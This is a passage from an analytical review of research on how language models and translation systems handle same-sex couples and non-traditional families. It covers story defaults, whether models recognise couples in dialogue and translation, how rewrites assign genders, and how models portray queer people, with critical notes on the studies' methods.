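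Shieh and colleagues defend the census as a minimum baseline. They wanted to measure how far models leave groups out beyond existing inequalities, and they point out that a more ambitious standard of fairness would first have to go past the census figure. This defence is reasonable, but it works only if the baseline counts the right population.

Proportional shares also make little difference to a single request. If a woman who has not mentioned her wife asks Claude 2.0 for a love story, she will get one about a man and a woman about 99% of the time. With a perfectly proportional model, she would still get one about 94% of the time. She would gain more from a model that asked about the couple's genders or left them open. The proportional model is more useful to a school that uses hundreds of stories, because some of them will be about couples like hers.

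Ordinary advice often doesn't require deciding what share of replies should mention a husband. A reply about how to split the bills, for example, doesn't need to mention one at all.

### A nurse in love

Researchers can also compare a model with itself instead of with an outside population. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for a love story about a nurse, and varied the opening across five conditions with 201 outputs each. In one condition, the model wrote freely. Two fixed part of the opening without giving the nurse a gender, one referred to the nurse and "his partner", and one marked the nurse as a woman. Three models then scored the stories on features such as whether the couple was different-sex or same-sex.

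When the model wrote freely, the stories scored 0.990 for a different-sex couple and 0.000 for a same-sex one, and the nurse was usually a woman. Results were similar for the other openings without a gender and for the one with a female nurse. After "his partner", the different-sex score fell to 0.683 and the same-sex score rose to 0.199. In some of those different-sex stories, the model changed the plot so that the nurse turned out to be a woman, even though it had just written about a nurse and "his partner".

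The score of 0.199 is nearly six times the 3.5% in the survey above, and it appeared only when the nurse was a man. Rios-Sialer reads this as an association between male nurses and gay relationships, which is an old stereotype. There was no such increase for female nurses, so lesbian nurses remained absent from the stories. A tester who pooled all five conditions and reported a single share of same-sex couples would have missed this difference, and might have concluded that the model was doing rather well on inclusion.

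The experiment also offers a general way to measure a default. The tester gives each story a list of scores, one for each feature of interest, and the default is the average of these lists over all the stories (Rios-Sialer calls it the barycenter, or centre of mass). A story's deviance is its distance from that average. If the average deviance is low, the model keeps writing nearly the same story, at least in the scored features.

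This simplified example uses only the two couple scores, one for different-sex couples and one for same-sex couples. The free stories average 0.990 and 0.000 on these scores, and that average is the default. A story about a man and a woman scores 1 and 0, so its straight-line distance from the default is only 0.01. A story about two women scores 0 and 1 and is about 1.41 away. After "his partner", the default moves to 0.683 and 0.199, which puts the straight story 0.37 away and the same-sex story 1.05 away. Same-sex couples are still further from the default than straight couples, but the gap is smaller.

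This avoids any argument about census figures, since the default is whatever the model tends to write. It also means that the measure cannot be used to judge whether a default is unfair. A model that wrote only about same-sex couples would have just as strong a default, and stories about a man and a woman would count as deviant. Rios-Sialer accepts this and leaves it to the people affected to choose which features matter and how to score them. Single parents, for example, could score whether a story's household has one adult or two, which the couple scores do not measure.

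The experiment is narrow evidence about families because it covers one model, one occupation with a strong female stereotype, and one kind of story that must include a couple. The judges were also models and may share some of the assumptions being tested. The 0.000 result rules out a true rate of same-sex couples near 3.5% fairly firmly, but it can't distinguish a model that never writes such couples from one that matches the rate among married people in England and Wales. If the true rate were 1%, 201 stories would still contain none about 13% of the time. The comparison between male and female nurses is more reliable, because a gap between roughly 0.2 and almost zero is far too large to be chance.

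### What newer tests add

Later studies of stories mostly measure something related to the couple default, not the default itself. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, including Shieh, 2026) examines nationality. *We Don't Talk About That* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2024) used mixed methods to study stories in Swedish and English, and found that the models often treated dominant identities as the default. This suggests the pattern is not limited to prompts about Americans, although "dominant identities" covers far more than straight couples.

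*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), the most useful recent work on this question, collected more than 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 recent models. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a low income, and left the rest to the model. Three models then extracted a profile of the character, including sexual orientation, marital status and whether the person had children. The team looked for pairs of traits with a lift of at least 2, meaning that they occurred together at least twice as often as they would if unrelated.

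Their results suggest that a model's default family changes with whatever else the user has mentioned:

| Trait in the prompt | What the model tended to add | Models with the link, of 23 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive politics | Single | 18 | 2.7 |
| Unemployed | Divorced or separated | 16 | 2.4 |
| Low income | Widowed | 14 | 3.1 |
| Works in the arts | Unmarried partnership | 14 | 2.9 |
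| Works in science or technology | No children | 7 | 3.3 |
| Lives in a city | No children | 5 | 3.9 |

A model may therefore assume a different family for a user who mentions losing a job than for one who doesn't. A panel of British volunteers judged that all six links reinforce harmful stereotypes. Models may not have a single narrow default, because they also write about divorced people and people without children, though more often when the character is unemployed or lives in a city.

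However, lift doesn't show whether a group is mostly left out. If 1% of all characters were widowed, a lift of 3.1 would mean about 3% of poor characters were, and widowed characters would still be rare. Updating the 2023 figures would require the overall shares of straight and same-sex characters, which the published associations don't give. The associations do show why results from one model may not hold for another, even from the same company. About 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men.

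A shift toward gender-neutral wording could also make the old method misleading on current models. The University of Washington (2026) describes a study in which six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, continued a line of a story about an animal thousands of times. The models often called the animal "it" or avoided pronouns, and they almost never made it female. Melanie Walsh's team suspects that developers encouraged neutral wording to avoid gender bias, but can't check this for models whose training is secret.

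Neutral wording may work better for people than for animals, since "your spouse" leaves room for a wife but "it" does not leave room for a vixen. But if current models write more love stories without pronouns, a count like the one from 2023 would exclude more stories. Straight couples could still make up 99% of those counted, even if most of the model's couples no longer had a stated gender. A new count would have to report couples without a stated gender separately.

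## Do models recognise a same-sex couple the user has described?

When a woman writes "my wife", she has already stated her partner's gender, and the model only has to preserve it. Chatbot models tested in 2024 and 2025 mostly did so when the text stated people's genders or used a clear pronoun. Commercial translation services did much worse in late 2023, and so did small models that had to recognise a couple from conversation alone. All of these systems are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the models of late 2026.

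### Couples the text only implies

Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, tested whether models recognise romantic relationships from dialogue equally well for all couples. They gave each model a conversation from a film script and asked it to choose the speakers' relationship from a list of 13, including spouses, siblings, friends and opponents. Spouses, lovers and people who were courting counted as romantic. Then they changed the speakers' names and asked again. The conversation stayed the same and the models ran at temperature 0, so any change in the answer had to come from the names.

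All 327 conversations were originally between a man and a woman, because the dataset had no romantic conversations between two people of the same gender. The team removed by hand the conversations in which words such as "sir" or "father" revealed a speaker's gender, which left 271. They then collected about 30 first names for each of four racial groups, ranging from names that Americans give almost only to boys (Jack), through neutral names (Campbell), to names given almost only to girls (Kristi). They tried every pairing of names within each group.

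The main measure was recall, the share of the romantic conversations that the model called romantic:

recall = romantic conversations called romantic / all romantic conversations

Precision is the share of the model's "romantic" answers that were right. The team also ran the test with the letters X and Y in place of names. The next table shows figures derived from the scores they published for that version.

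| Model | Romantic conversations called romantic | Other conversations called romantic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 146 of 212 (69%) | 37 of 59 (63%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 64 of 212 (30%) | 10 of 59 (17%) |
| Mistral 7B | 43 of 212 (20%) | 9 of 59 (15%) |

These are small models from 2023, and they did the task badly even without names in the conversations. Llama 2 7B labelled about two thirds of the romantic conversations as romantic, but it gave the same label to almost as large a share of the non-romantic ones. The other two models missed most of the couples.

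With names added, Llama 2 7B had lower recall for two men's names or two women's names than for one of each, and recall was lowest for two men's names. The other two models showed similar trends. Llama 2 7B's precision stayed between 0.78 and 0.84, and Sancheti and colleagues concluded that its romantic answers were about equally reliable for every pairing. But 212 of the 271 conversations were romantic, so a model that answered "romantic" every time would also have scored 0.78. It seems safer to read the result as a difference in what the model tended to assume about two people, since it showed little sign of understanding the conversations.

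### Is it the couple or the names?

Low recall for two men's names could have a cause other than heteronormativity. If one speaker has a gender-neutral name such as Campbell, the model can't tell whether the couple is straight, so a difference in recall between Campbell with Jack and Campbell with Kristi probably comes from the names Jack and Kristi. Recall for neutral names was higher when the other name was a woman's. Llama 2 7B may therefore associate women's names with romance whoever the partner is, which alone would lower the score for two men. The association possibly arises because films so often include women only as love interests.

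To check, Sancheti and colleagues named one speaker and called the other X. In Llama 2 7B, recall was 2 to 8 percentage points higher with a woman's name than with a man's, depending on the racial group and which speaker was named. In the other two models, the difference was under 4 points and occasionally went the other way. The team couldn't determine what this meant. If the model treats X as possibly a man and possibly a woman, then a man paired with X is possibly a male couple, and a stronger bias against male couples than against female couples would produce the same results.

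The result for two women is harder to explain without heteronormativity. Pairs of women scored lower than pairs of a man and a woman, but they should have scored highest if women's names alone made a conversation look romantic.

The gap was smaller for Asian and Hispanic names, probably because the model was worse at telling their gender. The team trained a simple classifier to predict a name's gender from Llama 2 7B's internal representation of it. The classifier was right for 99.9% of White names, 96.4% of Black names, 80.5% of Hispanic names and 53.3% of Asian names. The result for Asian names was slightly worse than always guessing the more common gender.

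The model also missed some straight couples. In a second experiment, every pair had one strongly male and one strongly female name, and recall was lowest, at 0.68, when both names were Asian (mostly Vietnamese names such as Tuan and Huong). The model may need to detect a man and a woman before it calls them a couple, which would make it miss straight couples when it can't identify the gender of their names. This can't be the whole explanation, because recall was 0.71 on the same conversations with X and Y as the names, which indicate no gender. The team found no strong evidence of bias against interracial couples as such.

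Swapping the two genders, so that a woman spoke the man's lines and a man spoke hers, made little difference to recall. This is evidence against the concern that screenwriters write differently for men and women, so that a woman's lines sound wrong coming from Jack. A bigger limitation is that the "same-sex couples" were all straight couples with new names. Two husbands might talk to each other differently, and the data had no examples of such conversations.

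Most people who ask a chatbot about their own family use a phrase such as "my wife", which makes the relationship easier to recognise than it is in the experiment. The experiment is closer to a request in which someone pastes in a long argument with Anna about the nursery and asks for advice without explaining who Anna is.

### A sentence that loses a wife

Translation offers a cleaner test, because the original sentence states the relationship outright. Stewart and Mihalcea (2024), in *Whose wife is it anyway?*, tested the services that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell to developers. They translated from Spanish, French and Italian into English. One of their sentences was "La abogada besó a su esposa":

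- "La abogada" is a lawyer who is a woman. Both the article and the ending show it.
- "Besó a" means "kissed".
- "Su" can mean "his" or "her". It doesn't show whose wife this is.
- "Esposa" means "wife".

English uses the same word for male and female lawyers, so only the possessive can show that this lawyer is a woman. The correct translation is "The lawyer kissed her wife". If a system writes "The lawyer kissed his wife", the result is a natural sentence about a man, and someone who reads only the English can't spot the mistake. The same error can occur in translations from French and Italian, because their words for "his" and "her" agree in gender with the wife, not the lawyer.

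Stewart and Mihalcea combined 100 occupation words, half masculine and half feminine, with five sentence patterns and six words for a partner. This gave up to 3,000 sentences per language. A translation counted as correct if its possessive matched the gender of the person with the occupation. Of the systems tested, Amazon's did best on same-sex couples, getting 51% of those sentences right, compared with 100% of the sentences about a man and a woman.

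A system could get that second score without using the first half of the sentence. If it always wrote "his" before "wife" and "her" before "husband", it would be right for every straight couple and wrong for every same-sex one. Amazon's 51% shows that its system did sometimes use the lawyer's gender. But a developer who tested it only on straight couples would have seen a perfect score and missed the shortcut.

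Accuracy on same-sex couples also varied a lot by occupation, from 15% for judges to 66% for athletes. The word for the partner seems to have mattered even more. Stewart and Mihalcea fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a sentence changes the odds of a correct translation, to 11,070 translations of same-sex sentences. Its coefficients imply the following for a woman in an average occupation, translated from French by Amazon:

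| Partner | Predicted chance of "her" |
|---|---|
| Fiancée | 79% |
| Girlfriend | 71% |
| Wife | 16% |

The system translated sentences about an engaged lesbian couple fairly well, but usually changed one of the women to a man when the couple was married. The paper doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that "his wife" is far more common in English than "his fiancée", and these systems favour fluent output. For otherwise identical sentences, Google's odds of a correct translation were about half of Amazon's, and Microsoft's were about a fifth of Amazon's.

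Occupations with more women did slightly worse in the regression, although the paper had predicted that they would do better. Better-paid occupations and those with older workers also did slightly worse. Stewart and Mihalcea suggest that the systems had learned more conservative norms for dentists and judges than for athletes. That is possible, but these effects were small compared with that of the word "wife", and the employment figures came from the United States, not from the countries where people speak these languages.

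### Language models as translators

Those three services were specialised translators, and general language models seem to use context better. *The GenderQueer Test Suite* (Friðriksdóttir, 2024) compared 17 systems translating from English into Icelandic, which has three words for a plural "they": "þær" for women, "þeir" for men and "þau" for a mixed group. One test passage is "These women are my neighbors. They are lesbians. They have two children." A translation that uses "þau" in the last sentence implies that at least one of the parents is a man.

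Most of the systems built on large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, almost always chose the right word for a plural "they". The lightweight systems rarely got more than 60% right and hardly ever used the feminine. This is the most encouraging result in the area and the closest to a family question, because the passage describes two women with children and the systems must keep referring to them as women.

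Friðriksdóttir expected heteronormative systems to choose "þau" more often when a passage mentioned children. The evidence was mixed. The preference for "þau" was stronger in the passages without children, though there were fewer of those. She still thinks the hypothesis largely holds, because some systems that did poorly with "this woman and this man" did much better once the pair had children. Some of the errors probably came from grammar. Icelandic speakers traditionally use the masculine for a group whose gender they don't know, and a system that does the same turns two mothers into two fathers rather than a straight couple.

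*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) also found a large gap between a language model and an older translator. It used languages such as Turkish and Finnish, in which one pronoun covers both "he" and "she". When the rest of the sentence made clear who the pronoun referred to, GPT-4 translated it correctly 89.3% of the time and Google Translate 55.5%. The study didn't test sentences about couples, so it supports the Icelandic result only indirectly, in that a system that uses context better should also be better at keeping track of the lawyer's gender.

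Getting better at recognising gender cues doesn't remove a model's default when the text contains none. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) had translation systems and language models translate gender-ambiguous English sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch, and both tended to choose masculine forms, with some exceptions in Dutch. If a woman writes that her spouse is a lawyer and doesn't mention the spouse's gender, a Spanish translation may well describe the spouse as a man.

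### Rewriting what the user wrote

People also ask chatbots to tidy up an email or turn notes into a report. The model then has to write new sentences about people the text already describes. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from Apple, contains 640 short English texts for testing how models do this. A hundred people in Ireland, India and the United States wrote the texts, which are mostly messages and notes and average 66 words. Each text is about one main person, whom the writer refers to with "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun at all.

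The dataset also suits summaries, but the published trial used two rewriting requests, one for a journalistic style and one for a funnier version. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as they stood in April 2025. A rewrite counted as an error if it added a gender that the text didn't give or changed one that it did. Another model marked the rewrites first, and people checked its marking.

When the text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. Kotek and colleagues report that these errors occurred only where the model imposed a heterosexual reading. When the text used "they" or no pronoun, both models often added a gender, and they followed stereotypes when they did.

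In one example, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o's version describes Eli waiting for "her husband". In another, the writer is about to marry Kelsey and looks forward to calling her "my wife". Gemini rewrites this as a joke about Kelsey making "an honest man" of the writer. A third writer says that Emma has broken up with them, and Gemini calls Emma "his partner".

None of these three texts states the gender that the model got wrong. Eli is usually a man's name, so that case is close to a misreading. The people marrying Kelsey and missing Emma could be men, but the model was wrong to treat this as certain. The translators made the same inference, that a person is the opposite gender to their partner. The models didn't always make it. When another writer announced that they would soon call Joselyn "my wife", GPT-4o reported that a local resident had announced "their engagement".

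The 2.2% figure that the paper gives near these examples covers everything that went wrong outside the main test, and heteronormative errors are an unknown part of it. It also includes turning a singular "they" into a plural, assuming that someone who hunts is a man, and replacing "he" with "they" for a male florist. It even includes a change most readers would accept, in which "Regina's spouse", whom the original calls "him", became "Regina's husband".

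Errors about couples can be rare across all the rewrites but still common in texts that mention a partner. Most of the 640 texts are about a journalist, a neighbour or a roofer and don't mention a couple. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the rewrites involved a partner and that the model got the couple wrong in 0.5% of all rewrites. The error rate for texts about couples would then be 10%. A useful error rate would count only the texts that mention a partner, and the paper doesn't publish one.

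Models can also get a stated family relationship wrong when the text resembles something familiar. In a study reported in July 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, altered an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he's my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The new version said explicitly that the surgeon was his father, but some models still answered that she was his mother. This isn't good evidence of heteronormativity, because the models were probably repeating a well-known answer, and one that people originally used to expose sexism. But it shows that writing "father" isn't always enough for a model to answer correctly. Something similar happened in Rios-Sialer's love stories, where the nurse with "his partner" sometimes turned out to be a woman, though there the model was contradicting its own opening.

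### What the tests hold constant

The results are hard to compare because each team kept something different fixed.

| Test | What stays the same | What varies | How the text shows the couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sancheti and colleagues | The conversation | The two names | By implication |
| Stewart and Mihalcea | The sentence pattern | Both people's genders | Through grammar and a word such as "wife" |
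| Friðriksdóttir | Most of the passage | The neighbours' genders | In plain words, in some passages |
| Kotek and colleagues | The facts, which the rewrite should keep | Each writer's own text | Sometimes with a word such as "husband" |

The film and translation tests both include a matched straight couple, so a difference in accuracy can be attributed to the couple's genders. The translation test is stronger because the right answer is in the sentence. Its weakness is that the test sentences are unrealistic. A person who needs a translation usually has a whole letter, and another line in it may make clear that the lawyer is a woman.

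*ProText* has more natural writing but no matched couples. Testing whether the mention of Eli's husband caused the error would require the same text about a woman cooking for her husband, and another about Eli cooking for his wife. The dataset also mostly avoids texts with several people, because its writers found them confusing. Kotek and colleagues noticed informally that models sometimes mix up people's genders when a text includes more than one person, as questions about families nearly always do.

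### What a misreading does to the advice

Suppose a woman in Tel Aviv writes, "My wife and I want a baby. Where do we start?" If the model treats the wife as a husband, it will probably give the standard advice for a straight couple, which is useless to her: track ovulation, have sex on the right days and see a doctor if nothing has happened after a year.

Some software already treats same-sex couples as heterosexual. In *Minority stress theory applied to conception, pregnancy, and pregnancy loss*, a set of interviews with LGBTQ+ people, one participant describes a pregnancy app that showed when she would ovulate and instructed her and her partner to have sex. The app presumably had a fixed script, whereas a chatbot that makes this mistake after a user mentions her wife has failed to use information it was given.

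She needs quite different advice, some of it about the law. *Families and Choice*, a study of same-sex parents in Israel, explains that lesbian women there can get funded IVF if they need it and can use Israeli or foreign sperm banks. They are not allowed to use a donor they know, or to have one partner carry a baby conceived with the other's egg. An answer written for a husband and wife would leave out the sperm banks and the funding. It would also not warn her against asking a friend to be the donor, which might be the couple's first idea.

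A model therefore needs to recognise the couple, but that isn't enough for a correct answer. A model that understood "my wife" could still recommend that the user carry her wife's egg, because this is legal in many other countries. It would also need to know where the couple live, and might have to ask.

When a model misreads a user's identity, the support it offers with medical advice can also change. In the HIV test that *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* describes, the newer version of ChatGPT was more likely to direct lesbian, gay and transgender users to services that would welcome them. It would presumably not have suggested those services to a user whose identity it had missed.

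The woman in Tel Aviv would notice "your husband" in the reply and, with some irritation, correct it and get a better answer. The error is more serious when someone else reads the output. If a clinic uses a model to translate her letter or rewrite her notes, and the model changes "her wife" to "his wife", the doctor receives a fluent document about a man and his wife. The doctor might then order a semen test for a male patient who doesn't exist, and the woman may never see the error that caused it.

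## How do models describe people outside the expected family?

A model can read "my wife" correctly and still describe the couple as if being gay were the main thing about them. Researchers test for this by stating someone's identity or family status in the prompt and studying what the model adds. In these tests, recent chat models rarely insulted gay or transgender people, but they kept bringing up the person's identity when the subject was rent or holiday plans. The evidence about marriage and children is weaker, and nobody seems to have tested how models portray adoptive parents or step-parents.

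### A neighbour, a straight neighbour and a lesbian neighbour

Many tests compare a sentence about a lesbian neighbour with one about a neighbour. If the model writes something worse in the first case, the cause could be the word "lesbian" or the mention of any sexuality. Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026) separated these causes in *QueerGen* by adding a sentence about a straight neighbour. They call "the neighbour" unmarked, "the straight neighbour" non-queer-marked and "the lesbian neighbour" queer-marked.

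They combined 10 subjects, such as a cousin or an employee, with 10 sentence openings to make 100 unmarked prompts, such as "The cousin dreams of being a". Adding each of 30 identity words, 20 queer and 10 non-queer, to these prompts made 3,000 more. Fourteen models, all now old, completed every prompt with a single word. Four were masked language models (two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa), an older type that fills in blanks and can't hold a conversation. The other ten were chat models, six open (Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1) and four closed (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each).

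Sosto and colleagues scored the completions in four ways:

- Sentiment is how positive or negative the added word is by itself, from −1 to 1. "Kill" scores −0.69 and "teacher" scores 0.
- Regard is how much respect the whole sentence shows the person. A classifier divides its score among negative, neutral and positive, with "xyz" in place of the identity so that the word "lesbian" can't affect the result.
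- Toxicity is the average of five scores between 0 and 1, for general toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks and threats.
- Diversity is the number of different words in 100 completions.

The next table shows how many models of each type had the lowest average sentiment for queer-marked subjects. The last two columns show how many models had score differences between the three kinds of subject that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

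| Type of model | Queer-marked lowest on sentiment | Sentiment differed | Toxicity differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Open chat | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Closed chat | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The masked models were the worst. In an article about the project, Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink report that BERT Base completed one sentence with "teacher" for a non-queer identity and "slave" for a queer one. The open chat models produced little toxic language about anyone, but most still used less positive words for subjects marked as queer.

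Most of the closed models wrote more toxic words about unmarked subjects than about marked ones, and the words both Gemini models wrote about unmarked subjects were negative on average. Sosto and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused this by making models more careful around identity words than elsewhere. In one possible example, DeepSeek R1, an open model, wrote that "the individual" often behaves like a "fool", but that "the genderqueer individual" often behaves like an "androgynous".

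This reversal is less well supported than the result for masked models. The toxicity difference was statistically significant only in GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The unmarked average also comes from only 100 completions, against 2,000 for queer-marked subjects, so one rude word affects it twenty times as much. The measures also disagree, since Gemini 2.0 Flash's completions for unmarked subjects had the worst words but the most positive regard. The reversal doesn't show bias against straight people, because subjects labelled straight, such as "the straight neighbour", are also marked.

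The non-queer words show that mentioning any identity changes the output. Sosto and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the models' word choices. It is 0 when two groups get the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they share no words. The two marked groups were 0.39 apart, and each was about 0.60 from the unmarked group. Without the straight neighbour for comparison, the whole difference would have seemed to come from the word "lesbian". Some of the 0.60 distance probably comes from the small number of unmarked completions, since a small sample misses many words that a larger one includes.

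Some of the non-queer words are poor controls, though. Most people are "allosexual", meaning they feel sexual attraction, but few use the word. GPT-4o wrote that the allosexual classmate had earned a living as a "prostitute", presumably because the word contains "sexual". A score that averages this with completions about "the straight classmate" is hard to interpret.

### What one word leaves out

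None of the sentence openings mentions a partner, child or parent, and the only relative used as a subject is a cousin. The closest result to a family default came from BERT Base, which gave a cisgender woman a family-oriented dream and a cisgender man a professional one. This is a stereotype about women, regardless of their sexual orientation.

Polite wording is also very weak evidence of how a model answers questions about family. For instance, a model that uses polite words could still leave two mothers out of its advice on school forms, or include them only in a final paragraph about "other families".

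Sentiment scores miss stereotypes that sound pleasant. GPT-4o Mini's most common word was "writer" for queer-marked subjects and "teacher" for non-queer-marked ones. All 23 models that Le Jeune and colleagues tested linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries. A model that often makes non-binary characters painters but rarely plumbers portrays non-binary people narrowly. This is an example of second-order bias, which remains when open hostility has gone.

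For five of the chat models in *QueerGen*, the most common word for queer-marked subjects was "person", whereas for unmarked ones it was a role such as "doctor", "leader" or "musician". A sentence like "The bisexual neighbour is a person" is inoffensive, but it gives the neighbour no role.

*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) used the Stereotype Content Model, a theory from social psychology that rates groups on qualities such as warmth and competence. Both people and models gave more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities when answering survey questions. The models also produced stereotyped portrayals in creative writing, which is closer to the stories a parent or teacher might request.

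### Conversations that return to identity

Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, looked for second-order bias in ordinary conversations. The revised paper covers the open models Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 35B (from 2026). Each model played one side of a conversation, either a chat with a friend or a discussion about renting a home, seeing a doctor, work or a letter of recommendation. The prompt gave one person an identity, such as "gay man" (queer), "straight man" (marked non-queer) or just "man" (unmarked). The team collected 18,600 responses from each model in each setting.

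Two of the prompts are closer to the topic of family than anything in *QueerGen*. In one, a friend asks how the character feels about their family, and in the other, about their holiday plans. When Gemma played a cisgender man, the character talked about a small gathering with his ageing parents and his siblings. When it played a gay man, the character complained that his family didn't understand him and that an aunt had asked at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

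Either reply would be fine by itself. To check for a pattern, the team removed the identity words from all the responses and trained a simple classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, to predict which group the prompt had named. The table shows the share of each group's responses that the classifier identified correctly in the chats between friends.

| Model | Queer | Marked non-queer | Unmarked |
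|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94% | 83% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 91% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79% | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 81% | 66% | 33% |

Queer responses were the easiest for the classifier to identify in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting. But these figures probably exaggerate the difference. The list of identities has 20 queer phrases, nine marked non-queer ones and three unmarked ones, so the classifier saw far more queer responses than others. A classifier of this kind normally favours the most common group when it is unsure, which raises its accuracy on that group and lowers it on the rest. The paper describes no correction for this.

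The words typical of each group are better evidence than the classifications. In Gemma's chats between friends, "misgendered", "hormones" and "journey" were typical of queer characters, while "oven", "alarm" and "meals" were typical of unmarked ones. Doctors' conversations with queer patients turned to hormones and transition, while those with other patients covered a wider range of complaints. Ghosal and colleagues compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a transgender patient comes in with an unrelated complaint and has to answer questions about gender. For both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5, "pronouns" was among the words most typical of queer responses in every setting except letters of recommendation.

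(The results for gpt-oss-120b are the least trustworthy. Its typical words for the other groups include programming terms such as "kwargs" and "regex", so some of its responses can't have been conversations at all.)

The team also sorted the responses into topics and measured how differently the topics were distributed between groups. If P and Q are two groups' shares of each topic and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

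D = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(t) log₂ [P(t) / M(t)]

and the sum runs over every topic t. Suppose half of the gay characters' replies about the holidays concerned family conflict, and only a tenth of the other characters' did. With conflict and everything else as the only two topics, D would be about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The real divergences between queer and unmarked responses were above zero for every model and setting, but with so many responses even a small difference would pass that test. The size of a divergence can't be compared between models or settings either, because the topics differ each time.

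In Llama's chats, the topics that came up more for queer characters included one with "parents" and "frustrating" among its key words and another with "mom" and "journey". The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two family prompts, so it's unclear how often chats about a gay character described a happy Christmas.

### Could readers tell?

Ghosal and colleagues then asked LGBTQ+ readers to guess whether the character in a chat was queer, again with the identity words removed. Three people read each of 204 texts from Gemma and 204 from Llama, half of them about queer characters. Some texts contain no clue, so a reader can only guess. To allow for this, the team assumed that the chance of k readers out of three answering "queer" was

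P(k) = C(3,k) × [ (1 − p) θ^k (1 − θ)^(3−k) + p (½)^3 ]

Here C(3,k) is the number of ways to choose k readers from three, p is the share of texts without a clue, and θ is the chance that a reader answers "queer" when a text has one. For texts about queer characters, the best fit put p at 0.62 for Gemma and 0.26 for Llama, with θ very close to 1 for both, so about 38% of Gemma's texts and 74% of Llama's contained a clue. With Llama's values, all three readers would answer "queer" for about 77% of the texts, which is the 74% with a clue plus an eighth of the rest.

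The estimates for queer characters barely changed when the team counted "undecided" as "not queer" instead of "queer". The estimates for non-queer characters did change, so the comparison between the groups is less reliable than the figures for queer characters alone.

A clue to someone's sexuality isn't necessarily a fault. A gay man who mentions his boyfriend is doing what a straight man does when he mentions his wife, and a model that removed every such remark would hide gay couples. The problem is when a model portrays a gay man as unable to discuss Christmas without an argument about his sexuality. The readers' task doesn't separate these cases, but the lists of words and topics partly do.

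Some of the conflict is also realistic. The lesbian mother in the Pew interviews whose daughter had to explain that her mother wasn't the nanny might well bring it up with a friend. Ghosal and colleagues accept this, and argue that portrayals should differ only where there is a documented difference in people's lives. But they had no conversations between real people to compare with the models' chats, so it's unclear how often a gay man asked about his holidays would mention his sexuality. The strongest reply to the objection that the conflict is realistic is that the models' letters of recommendation for all three groups had many topics in common. A model that can write about a queer student's coursework could presumably also write about a queer tenant's budget.

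### Marriage and children in South Asian languages

All of these tests were in English. Le Jeune and colleagues found that about half of the harmful links a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages they tested. An English test could therefore miss much of what a model writes about unmarried people in Hindi or Tamil.

Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Purdah and Patriarchy*, tested family status directly. (Purdah is a set of practices that restrict women's visibility and social roles.) They described people by religion (Hindu or Muslim), gender, marital status (married, divorced, widowed or single) and number of children (none, one or many), which gives 48 combinations. For each combination, the model wrote to-do lists, stories, and descriptions of hobbies and values in ten languages, six of them Indo-Aryan (including Hindi, Urdu and Bengali) and four Dravidian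 (including Tamil and Telugu). The team used only mT0-xxl, a model from 2022, because the three alternatives they tried produced nonsense or were too slow. The results are weak evidence about current chatbots because the model is so old.

The team translated the outputs into English and searched them for 923 words that research on South Asia connects with these identities. They scored each word by how often it appeared and how rare it was elsewhere:

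score = Σ (share of the text that is word t) × [ log( (N + 1) / (d + 1) ) + 1 ]

The sum runs over the listed words, N is the number of combinations of identity and task, and d is the number of those in which the word appears. Words already in the prompt don't count. A high score can mean praise as well as contempt, since the list for married people includes "happy" and "dignified".

Married people had the highest scores, largely because the models praised them. Their to-do lists scored 0.206 in the Indo-Aryan languages, compared with 0.173 for single people, whose lists used negative words more often. The stories used "love" and "happy" for married Hindu men, "lonely" for single men, "fight" for divorced men and "isolate" for single Muslim mothers. One Bengali to-do list for a married Hindu mother of many children said that the most important thing was to make the house "successful, clean,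 and tidy".

The number of children made little difference to the scores. Indo-Aryan to-do lists scored 0.181 for people with no children and 0.179 for people with many. In the Dravidian languages, people with many children scored slightly higher. Rinki and colleagues conclude that the model had no consistent norm about the number of children, but their method could easily have missed one. For example, a Telugu description of a divorced Muslim man without children included the claim that such a person would have "few if any interests and passions". The score did not reflect this insult because the word list was based on research that discussed the stigma of childlessness mainly for women.

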